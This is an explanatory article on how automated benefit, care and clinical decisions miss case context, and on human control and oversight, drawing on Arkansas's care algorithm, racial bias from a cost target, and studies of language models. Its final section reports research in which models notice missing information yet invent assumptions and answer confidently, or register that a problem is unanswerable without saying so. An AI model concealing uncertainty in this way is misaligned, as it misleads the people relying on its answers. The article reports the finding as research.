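# Contextual judgement in automated decisions and human oversight of their outcomes

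## What automated decisions, context and purpose mean

An automated decision is one in which software decides a person's case or largely determines the outcome. Welfare agencies use such software to calculate benefits and choose which claims to investigate, banks use it to grant or refuse credit, and employers use it to sort job applications. The software works from recorded facts about a person, and the record sometimes lacks the fact that should settle the case. Administrators knew this difficulty long before computers, because the common rules that let them deal with thousands of people do not fit everyone. Automation adds speed and scale, so one badly drawn rule can produce many wrong decisions before anyone notices.

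### From application to follow-up

In an invented case, Mrs Doyle, who is 81, applies to her local authority for help at home, and her daughter fills in the online form. Mrs Doyle cannot wash or dress without help and can no longer cook safely. The form has a yes-or-no question about whether another adult lives in the house. Her husband does, so the daughter ticks yes. He has dementia, but the form has no place to record that.

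The software then applies its rule. It adds 3 points for help with washing, 2 for dressing and 2 for meals, then subtracts 3 because there is another adult in the home, which leaves 4. A person with 6 or more points gets ten hours of care a week, a person with 3 to 5 gets four hours, and a person with fewer is refused. Mrs Doyle therefore gets four hours.

Next the authority has to decide who, if anyone, looks at the file. It has too few caseworkers to read every file, so they check only refusals and forms with contradictory answers. This is risk-based review, in which people focus on the cases or systems rated riskiest and give the others less attention or none. Mrs Doyle's form has no contradictory answers, so a letter awarding four hours goes out that night, although no member of staff has opened the file.

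Mrs Doyle may appeal. If she does, an officer can phone the house, hear about her husband and change the four hours to ten. This is an override, in which a person replaces the system's result with a different one. If she doesn't appeal, the authority can still notice the problem through outcome monitoring, which means checking many decisions against their purpose after staff or software have made them. It might visit a sample of households six months later. If it visits only households that complained, it learns the outcomes only for those households, a problem researchers call selective labels. If it merely counts how many letters went out on time, it will record Mrs Doyle's award as a success, since every answer on the form was true and the sum was right.

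The husband's dementia is part of the case context, the facts about a particular person or situation that bear on the right decision, whether or not anyone has recorded them. Deployment context is the wider setting: the population a system serves, the law, the staff and their workload, and how people use the output. The same points table might work fairly well in a town where carers live nearby and badly in a valley where they spend half of each paid hour driving, and an individual's form would not show this difference. Drift is change over time in cases, behaviour or rules that makes a system less suitable than it was when its owners tested it.

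The purpose of a decision is what it is meant to achieve, in this case giving people the care they need. Software cannot compute need directly, so the authority substitutes a measurable quantity, called the target. For Mrs Doyle, the target is a points total. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates this step with an employer who wants software to find good employees. Someone first has to decide whether a good employee is the one who sells most or the one who is never late. If the employer picks punctuality, and poorer staff live further out and get stuck in traffic more often, the software will mark them down even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

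### Who decides, and with what software

Mrs Doyle's award was a fully automated decision because no person took part in it. If the software had proposed four hours and a caseworker had signed the letter, the software's output would have been automated advice to a person. Australian guidance treats both as uses of an automated system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, covers software that decides, recommends, summarises a file, gives a preliminary assessment or does part of the fact-finding, for instance by matching data from different sources. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, uses nearly the same list. Statutes elsewhere draw the line differently.

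Automated advice can in practice determine a decision that a person formally makes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an English example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2017, police in Durham used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS regards this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it ran on its own. The definition of an automated decision includes the words "largely determines" to cover such cases.

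In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort the software into five classes. For most purposes, these reduce to three: rule-based software, statistical models and language models. The differences are easy to overlook, and 41 percent of the 91 widely cited papers on AI in government that they reviewed drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

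In rule-based software, people write the decision rules in code. The state platforms that determine eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California work this way, and so does Mrs Doyle's points table. Anyone with access can read such rules, although thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and even a clear rule can go wrong in practice. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

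A statistical model derives its rule from records of past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one such model, a logistic regression, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Logistic regression gives each recorded fact a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Experts can inspect these weights, but they cannot usefully inspect those of more complex models, such as deep neural networks, and have to test how those models behave instead.

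Language models are also statistical models, but a supplier trains them on general text and the organisation then adapts them to its own task, often using only written instructions. New York City used one in a chatbot for business owners without testing it enough on local law, and employers received wrong advice that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot only gave advice, but an agency could use the same kind of model to process applications. Developers also use language models to build agents, which carry out a series of steps such as looking up records and filing requests. With an agent, there may be no single point of decision for a person to check.

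All three can miss relevant context. Mrs Doyle's points table has no field for her husband's dementia. A model trained on past awards might treat household composition more finely than a flat three-point deduction does, but a spouse's dementia could affect its output only if past records included dementia and past awards had responded to it. A language model could pick the fact out of a free-text note if the form allowed notes and the daughter thought to write one. It would still have to give the fact the right weight, and it could apply the local rules on care only to the extent that someone had supplied them.

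### Why the law grants discretion, and why it limits it

A rule is a generalisation with a reason behind it. The authority deducts points for a second adult because a second adult can usually help. In some households the second adult can't help, so people such as Mrs Doyle lose points they should keep. Other applicants keep points they should lose, such as someone who lives alone but has three daughters on the same street who do all the cooking. Adding exceptions to the rule only partly fixes this. An exception for spouses with dementia would leave out the spouse with a broken hip and the son who works nights, and each new exception adds more to record and to get wrong.

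The law usually deals with this problem by granting discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes in light of a case's circumstances. Legislators signal it with phrases such as "the Secretary may" or with standards like "fit and proper person". In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's account, a decision is discretionary when the official, having established the facts, must still decide how much weight to give each of them. OPC's examples include deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts and whether to open an investigation.

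English law goes further and requires officials to use the discretion they have. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, explains that an official may adopt a general policy but must stay willing to listen to a case for departing from it. An official who applies the policy blindly has unlawfully "fettered" the discretion. If the statute behind Mrs Doyle's award let the authority provide such care as it thinks appropriate, a system that issued every award straight from the points table could be challenged on this ground. Sales thinks the doctrine may limit AI to assisting with such decisions, for example by flagging concerns for a person to examine. An Australian advisory council took a similar view in 2004, that systems which make decisions generally suit only non-discretionary ones. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every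 discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to get outside legal advice before they automate any discretionary decision.

Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, argues that discretion softens the failures of rules but also dilutes their advantages and opens the way to abuse. The first problem is unequal treatment. Two caseworkers who hear about Mr Doyle may award him different hours, one ten and the other six, without either acting improperly. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that front-line officials cannot do without discretion, because the rules they apply are often ambiguous or contradictory. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) takes up that argument and adds that decisions tend to become less uniform as discretion grows. Sales gives great weight to individual circumstances, but he also counts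 consistency among the real merits of automation. No immigration or welfare officer can check a decision against all the earlier ones, and people decide on whim, sometimes without knowing it. Discretion also takes up resources, since a caseworker who rings every applicant needs time that the authority then cannot use for care.

Giving decision-makers discretion does not guarantee that they will consider the circumstances of a case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports findings that simple decision trees using a handful of cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This could be because the rest of the file is seldom relevant or because judges seldom let it affect their decisions, and the model's accuracy does not show which. The paper notes that whether simple rules would make better decisions than judges is a separate question.

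The strongest case for keeping people involved rests on individual justice, not on people being more accurate. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends a view of individual justice in which each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and argues that only human judgement can provide this. A more accurate model would not meet that standard, because it would still generalise. Binns also recognises that organisations may distribute human judgement unevenly. The invented authority does this by giving a human reader to applicants the software would refuse but not to Mrs Doyle, whose award is too small to live on. Few legal systems rely entirely on rules or entirely on discretion. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) recommends, among other things, that officials and citizens have a recognised way to soften rules, and an appeal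 that can consider more than the points total is one modest version of that.

### Control and oversight

People can step in at several points along the chain, and all of these interventions are usually called "human oversight". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight. Control is operational, happens before or while a system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving managers a reason to avoid the next one. The local authority exercises control when it blocks refusals until a caseworker has read the file. Mrs Doyle's appeal is remedial oversight, and so is a later correction of awards found to be wrong.

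Some oversight starts earlier. Testers may attack a system before launch to find its faults, and an alarm may alert staff to an odd pattern while the system runs, but in both cases someone needs a means of control to act on what they find. The boundary between control and oversight also depends on what counts as the system. An inspector at the end of a production line is part of the control if the system includes the inspector, but provides oversight if the system is the line alone. Usage also varies. The EDPS's discussion of human oversight focuses mainly on intervention in real time, before an output takes effect, and Manheim and Homewood would class much of this as control.

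Control and remedial oversight have different requirements. Control needs limits that someone can state in advance, or a person who understands the case and can act before the letter goes out. Remedial oversight can take longer, but someone has to discover the harm, and it has to be reversible. Manheim and Homewood offer a crude measure, the product of coverage, detection and remediation. In an invented example based on the home-care appeals, one in ten people with too small an award appeals, officers recognise the mistake in eight of ten such appeals, and the authority corrects nine in ten of the mistakes they recognise. Appeals then repair about 7 percent of the errors (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072). Even if every such appeal led to a correction, the figure would rise only to 10 percent, because nine in ten people never appeal.

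Both also depend on the deployment context. If a self-driving car's safety plan relies on a passenger taking the wheel, the car loses that safeguard when the operator starts using it to carry children. In its checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) asks organisations to fit their oversight to the setting and the level of risk.

Mrs Doyle's four hours raise three questions, as would a refused loan or an unwarranted investigation. What can the system take into account about the person and the setting? What can reviewers correct, given what they see and the authority they have? And what can the organisation still know about whether its decisions serve their purpose?

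## Why recorded data and prediction targets leave out context

People determine what a system can take into account about a person long before that person applies. Designers decide what to ask, how to turn answers into codes, which codes the formula will use and what it should predict. Managers may later use the system in a place its designers never studied. Case context can be lost at each step, and the software cannot recover it, so someone has to go back to the person or the original file.

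### From a person to a score

Home-care assessments in the United States show the early steps clearly, because researchers have obtained some of the scoring rules. Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for most long-term help at home only if a person would otherwise need an institution such as a nursing home. Each state sets its own test for that need. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) compares the rules of four states and Washington, DC. All five start from the same questionnaire of more than 250 questions, written by interRAI, an international non-profit network of researchers.

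An assessor visits the applicant and records what they see and hear as codes. For activities such as bathing and dressing, the codes run from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), and the assessor must enter the most help the person needed in the past three days. Someone whose pain comes and goes may have had three good days and will then look independent. A second assessor visiting that afternoon would probably enter the same codes, so the questionnaire would have high inter-rater reliability, a standard measure of consistency, while missing much of what the person needs. Averaging can also lose context. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and charged debts to those with irregular work.

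The Nebraska health department's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) defends fixed periods as a way to make results comparable between people and over time, and Nebraska uses longer periods for events that happen less often. Its assessors also read psychological evaluations, incident reports and medication records to check the answers they hear. But the budget formula uses the codes assessors enter, so a psychologist's written evaluation affects the budget only if it leads the assessor to enter a different code. Language models can now read the written records directly, though they may misjudge them.

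The formula then uses only some of the codes. New Jersey's eligibility rule uses 12 questions and Nebraska's uses just over 70, while Washington, DC's leaves out the whole section on cognition. In Missouri, a person who has trouble making themselves understood gets points for it only if they also have trouble with everyday decisions. A person who needs someone to lay out their clothes or run their bath gets a point for it in Washington, DC but none in Missouri.

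Osman and colleagues ran one Missouri resident's answers through all five sets of rules. The resident had heart failure, severe pain and incontinence, had survived a stroke, and needed some help with washing and dressing and a lot with housework. This person would have qualified for care in Nebraska and Mississippi but not in New Jersey, Washington, DC or Missouri. Missouri had paid for the person's care for years, until it changed its formula. Osman and colleagues conclude that such formulas are budgetary tools and that no good version exists. Their comparison supports a narrower point, that officials' choices about questions and thresholds can determine who gets care even when the facts stay the same. A state with a limited budget must set a threshold somewhere, and the comparison cannot show which of the five sets of rules is right.

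Sometimes the decisive fact is never recorded in the data field meant for it. In Michigan, a woman qualified for a Medicaid programme for disabled adults who work. According to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, the state's computer system did not register her disability, so it treated her as an ordinary applicant who earned too much.

### The error that no model can remove

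Statistics puts an exact limit on what any system can do with an incomplete record. Call the recorded facts X and the right outcome Y, here the weekly hours of care a person needs. People with identical records can have different needs, and the variance of Y among them is written Var(Y|X). A system that sees only X must treat them alike, so it gives them all some figure f(X). Its average squared error for people with that record is

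Var(Y|X) + (E[Y|X] − f(X))²

where E[Y|X] is their average need. A better model can shrink the second term to zero by moving f(X) to the average. It can do nothing about the first.

Suppose 100 people have identical records, but 90 of them need 10 hours of care and 10 need 30. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is their mean need, (90 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 12 hours. This gives 90 people 2 hours too many and 10 people 18 hours too few, so the average squared error is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36. Giving everyone 10 hours would raise that error to 40. A larger training set would make the estimate of 12 more precise, and a more complex model would still predict 12 because the records are identical.

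The award depends on how the authority counts error. If it minimises the total hours by which awards are too high or too low, it should give everyone 10 hours. If it considers a missing hour more than nine times as bad as a surplus one, it should give everyone 30, at two and a half times the cost of the 12-hour award. Choosing how to count error is therefore a decision about money and harm, and no single figure gives all 100 people what they need.

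Only new information can lower the variance of 36. Suppose the authority adds a question that picks out eight of the ten people with high needs and nobody else. Those eight can then be given 30 hours. The other 92 still share a record, but only two of them need 30 hours, so the average variance across all 100 people drops to about 7.8. A question unrelated to need would leave it at 36. If designers merge codes, for example by treating "independent" and "needs supervision" as the same answer, the average variance can only rise or stay the same.

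The same limit applies to people. A caseworker who reads only the form has no information beyond X, so human review can reduce this part of the error only if the reviewer learns something that isn't on the form, perhaps by phoning the house. The formula also assumes that there is a right number of hours, but two conscientious nurses might disagree about it. Most agencies never measure that number, so they rarely know how large their own Var(Y|X) is.

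### Broken legs and individual justice

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a missing fact. A sociologist's equation uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict a 0.9 probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would reject the prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare and none occurred in the cases used to build it. The sociologist does not need such cases to know that a broken leg makes it hard to get to the cinema.

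Meehl nevertheless favoured statistical prediction and thought people should seldom depart from it. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a statistical result find too many exceptions, and that their changes make predictions worse more often than better. A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception because anyone can verify it and it almost determines the outcome, unlike a caseworker's impression that an applicant "seems to be coping".

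Among the 100 people with identical records, ten false exceptions are enough to cancel the benefit of individual review. A reviewer who visits everyone might correctly give 30 hours to all ten people with high needs, but wrongly give 30 hours to ten others and leave the remaining 80 at 10. The average squared error would be 40, worse than the 36 from giving everyone 12 hours without any visits. However, squared error penalises too much care as heavily as too little, and an authority more worried about neglect would accept more false exceptions than this calculation supports.

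Binns bases the case for human judgement on individual justice rather than accuracy, so Meehl's warning does not refute it. A statistical model assesses a person by the outcomes of other people with the same recorded features. Adding features makes the comparison group smaller, but the model still judges the person by that group's outcomes, so no amount of data would meet Binns's ideal of individual justice.

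But people also generalise, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). If individual justice forbids all generalisation, human officials cannot deliver it either. A nurse who concludes that an applicant's husband can't be trusted with the cooking because he has dementia is relying on what is usually true of people with dementia. Even in the broken-leg example, the sociologist reasons from what injured people in general can do.

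A more modest version of Binns's argument still holds after the reply. A nurse can decide which generalisation matters after meeting the person, and can give weight to a fact that nobody thought to put on the form, whereas the formula's designers had to make that choice in advance. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) similarly describes algorithms as following predetermined rules and being unable to adapt to novel or marginal circumstances. Green accepts that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis, but adds that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The modest version also depends on the conditions of the job, because a nurse who may not depart from the formula cannot act on what they notice about a person.

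### Home care in Arkansas

For about seventeen years, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a state nurse assessed each disabled person on the programme and used professional discretion to set their weekly hours of care. In 2016, Arkansas gave that decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, designed by interRAI. A nurse still visited and asked 286 questions, but the algorithm then placed the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed allowance between 6 and 81 hours a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

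The state wanted consistency and argued that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although recipients pointed out that the state had produced little evidence of either. Arkansas DHS's *Court Ordered Information* adds that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that it would allocate hours with an "objective tool".

By May 2016 the algorithm had cut hours for 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, and raised them for 43 percent. The department did not disclose the size of the gains and losses, so nobody outside it could tell whether care had moved towards those who needed it most. Seven severely disabled recipients later sued in state court and said they had lost 43 percent of their hours on average. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours to 32. Louella Jones went from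 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not cook, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated.

Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, traced how the system produced these results. Only about 60 of the questions counted towards the hours. One was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because they were an amputee. The answer was accurate but left out the amputation, which was the circumstance that mattered. On a handful of other questions, a rating of 3 instead of 4 could reduce some people's care by dozens of hours a month. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led interRAI, replied that any such system has difficult cases at its margins.

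Other people lost hours even though their records contained the relevant fact. The software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, and Fries later estimated that this reduced care for about 19 percent of recipients. Fries did not consider this an error and called the choice between the two versions very marginal. New York also used the version without diabetes. The supplier did admit to a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Collecting more context would not have helped these people or changed the number of hours attached to each tier, which the state chose itself. According to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who brought the cases, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

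The diabetes problem surfaced only because of a lawsuit. During a federal trial in 2016, the recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out by hand the tier of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff. After a break, the state's lawyer conceded that the software had used the wrong calculation. Senior officials had testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Appeals had exposed none of this. At one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help.

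The courts ruled on notice and did not decide whether the algorithm was accurate. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the federal judge held that the state had not adequately told people how it now set their hours. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule for it. The department then said it had no approved way to assess anyone, because federal officials would not let it go back to nurses' discretion. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for care hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The department eventually adopted a new rule, and the state supreme court dismissed its appeal as moot in April 2019.

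The replacement was simpler but still used algorithms. According to the recipients' lawyers in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, it classified 30 percent of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, often with immediate effect. The recipients sued again, and in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change how it handles cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). In January 2026 officials proposed moving eligibility decisions for in-home personal care from a contractor to physicians, according to KUAF's *Lawmakers question Medicaid in-home care eligibility proposal* (2026).

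Fries thought the state had introduced the algorithm badly. He says he advises clients to phase in changes and let staff make some adjustments to the results, and that Arkansas ignored this advice. He still defends the method as a research-based way to share out scarce care. Nobody compared the algorithm's hours and the nurses' hours with what people turned out to need, so the case does not refute him on that point.

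### When the target departs from the purpose

As its name suggests, Resource Utilization Groups sorts people by the resources they are likely to use, which may differ from what they need. Every automated decision makes some substitution of this kind. Managers can give staff a vague aim and rely on common sense to fill the gaps, but Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that an AI system needs a more precise objective than managers may be used to stating. That precise objective is usually something the organisation already measures.

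Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed how much can depend on the choice of prediction target. US hospitals and insurers were using a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that give extra nursing and easier appointments to people with complex needs. The purpose was to help the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs in the coming year, which are easy to measure from insurance claims. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

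The researchers found that at one large hospital, Black patients at the threshold for automatic referral to the programme had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore correctly predicted lower costs for them. If the hospital had referred equally sick patients equally often, the share of referred patients who were Black would have risen from 18 to 47 percent.

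The data already included the patients' illnesses. This error belongs to the second term of the formula above, the part that better design can remove, because the system had fitted f(X) to the average of the wrong quantity, cost. More cost data would only have improved its predictions of cost. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with measures of health, the gap in illness fell by 84 percent.

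Targets based on resources are still common. Since July 2025, Nebraska has assessed people with developmental disabilities using another interRAI questionnaire. The answers produce an index of the resources a person is expected to need, and this index determines the person's budget tier. If such an index is based on the care people received in the past, it will underestimate the needs of any group that received too little.

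By May 2026 Nebraska had reassessed 4,570 people. About 53 percent kept their tier, 24 percent moved up and 17 percent moved down. The state's Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS) makes a good argument for the change. Under the old system, families and providers asked for a new assessment when needs grew but had no reason to ask when needs shrank, so budgets followed increases more closely than decreases. Supervisors now also check every assessment that lowers a tier. The department takes the large share of unchanged tiers as a sign that the tool works, but the share would be just as large if the old and new budgets had missed the same needs.

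Individual cases suggest that some budgets are wrong. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes two brothers in their forties who, according to a psychologist, need one-to-one care around the clock. The new assessment moved both down two tiers. A reassessment later moved one back up a tier because he has a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. The formula presumably counts the tracheostomy, but the psychologist's conclusion had not been enough to keep either brother in his old tier. A recipient sued the state in May 2026, as Legal Aid of Nebraska announced in *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026). In August, Nebraska DHHS said in *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026) that it would seek an independent evaluation.

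### Moving a system to a new setting

A system with good data and a sensible target can still fail in a new setting, because the relation between the data and the target depends on where the system is used. Fries began developing his algorithms in the 1980s for nursing homes, where staff are always in the building. In a private house, the same codes for walking and eating don't show whether anyone is there at night. The choice between versions of an algorithm can also depend on the place. In his report to Arkansas, Fries judged that the version that counted diabetes suited the state slightly better than the one New York used.

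One well-documented failure of this kind involved a model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the model on records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure in Michigan was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 percent of all stays.

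The new setting may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic. But a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues strengthened the case that setting matters, finding that the model's performance varied even across nine hospitals in a single network. In 2022 Epic released a revised version for hospitals to train on their own patients' records before use.

Local training deals with differences between patient populations, at least until drift sets in, but it does not separate a patient's condition from the staff's response to it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that much of the original model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on their own suspicions. Orders for tests and drugs are part of the record, so a model can learn to detect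 that a doctor already suspects sepsis. A locally trained version could learn the same thing, and its alerts would then come too late to be of much use.

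## How well language models judge context

A language model can read the whole file, including the visit notes, letters and psychologists' reports that a points table leaves out. It can also ask the applicant questions and apply a standard such as "reasonable efforts" without anyone first converting it into points. It still cannot consider a fact that nobody has written down or asked about.

Suppose Mrs Doyle's local authority replaced its points table with a language model, and her daughter mentioned in a notes box that her father has dementia. The model would have to use that note instead of counting him as a carer. Without the note, it would have to detect that "another adult lives here" does not settle whether he can help, and request that information. It would then have to weigh the answer according to the purpose of the decision, here by awarding more hours. It would also have to identify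 its setting, including the authority's rules and the fact that the application was real. Researchers have tested all four abilities, though seldom on care applications, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Using the context supplied

Court cases are a good test of contextual judgement because the files are long and the law determines which facts should count. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding atrocities, and the appeal turned on whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the files contained a precedent supporting the conviction, and the other half contained one supporting reversal. The defendant was either remorseful and later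 worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal, a difference that should not affect the legal question.

Over 100 runs, GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character had no measurable effect on its decisions. The students behaved similarly. The judges favoured the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of those runs, while about 40 percent of the judges upheld it.

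However, GPT-4o had worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment, which at about 164,000 words was too long for it to take in. Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with newer models, some of which could read the full text. In half of the tests with the full text, the defendant's character did affect the result, though once in the opposite direction from its effect on the judges. The cues were subtle, and the summaries had probably removed them. An agency could lose a remark about dementia in the same way if it had one model summarise its files and another decide from the summaries. But Gemini 3 Pro read the full text and still followed precedent and ignored sympathy, so summarising does not fully explain the earlier result.

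*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case because a war crimes appeal is not routine work. The injured passenger's damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment came to $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law, as the case file presented it, capped such damages at $250,000. A court in Wyoming had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took that to be the state where both parties lived.

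GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken part in the original experiment gave it 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50. On this kind of task, the newer models did better than some earlier results would suggest. In a 2025 test that Posner and Saran cite, some models answered as many as half of the legal questions inconsistently when asked them again.

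Two features of the design limit what the perfect score can show. Running one model 200 times is more like asking the same judge 200 times than asking 200 judges, so it measures consistency on eight versions of one case. The file also contained findings of fact, the relevant law and a written argument from each side, so somebody had already worked out what mattered. That is rarely true of a benefits claim.

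### Noticing what is missing

If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, nobody can work out a dog's dose without knowing its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as they stand. A response counted as abstention if it admitted ignorance, pointed out the gap in the question or expressed uncertainty.

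The models did well on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were barely better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions they were built from, even in mathematics and science, and often made up the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training causes this because it rewards definite, correct answers.

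Those models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but tests of newer ones have found a similar weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 images, each paired with an instruction for a robot. The models abstained 41.3 percent of the time when the object named in the instruction was not in the image, but only 2.6 percent of the time when it was unclear which object the instruction meant. More reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to abstain.

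Models also differ in how readily they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with information removed and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2 and Claude put their first question on average 43 percent and 50 percent of the way through their actions, respectively, by which point an agent handling a claim might already have sent a letter.

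Later research has found much the same result but explained it differently. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote of a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, though they also saw models express doubt in their written reasoning and then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that these models identify missing information early on. The models still tended to do worse on such tasks than on answerable ones, even after a warning that something might be missing.

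*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that when a question lacks necessary information, a model usually identifies the gap, invents a default assumption and answers confidently. The paper compares this with the model's behaviour when the prompt tells it to answer if it can and abstain if it can't. The added instruction contains no facts about the problem, so any improvement must come from a greater readiness to abstain. The paper then presents a way to train this readiness into a model using a single unlabelled example.

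This is encouraging for an agency, since a habit is easier to change than an inability. A suitable instruction also raised abstention in the AbstentionBench tests without causing many needless refusals. But these tests generally remove something the question obviously needs, such as the dog's weight. Mrs Doyle's form has an answer in every box, so a model would notice that something is missing only if it doubted that a husband at home means help at home. A good score on incomplete sums is weak evidence that it would.

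### Weighing facts as the purpose requires

A decision-maker who knows all the facts must still judge who should come first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using the records of homeless households in St. Louis, where there is too little intensive housing support for everyone who needs it. Two models compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs of households, using full questionnaires. The researchers turned the results into a ranking, then repeated the process. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

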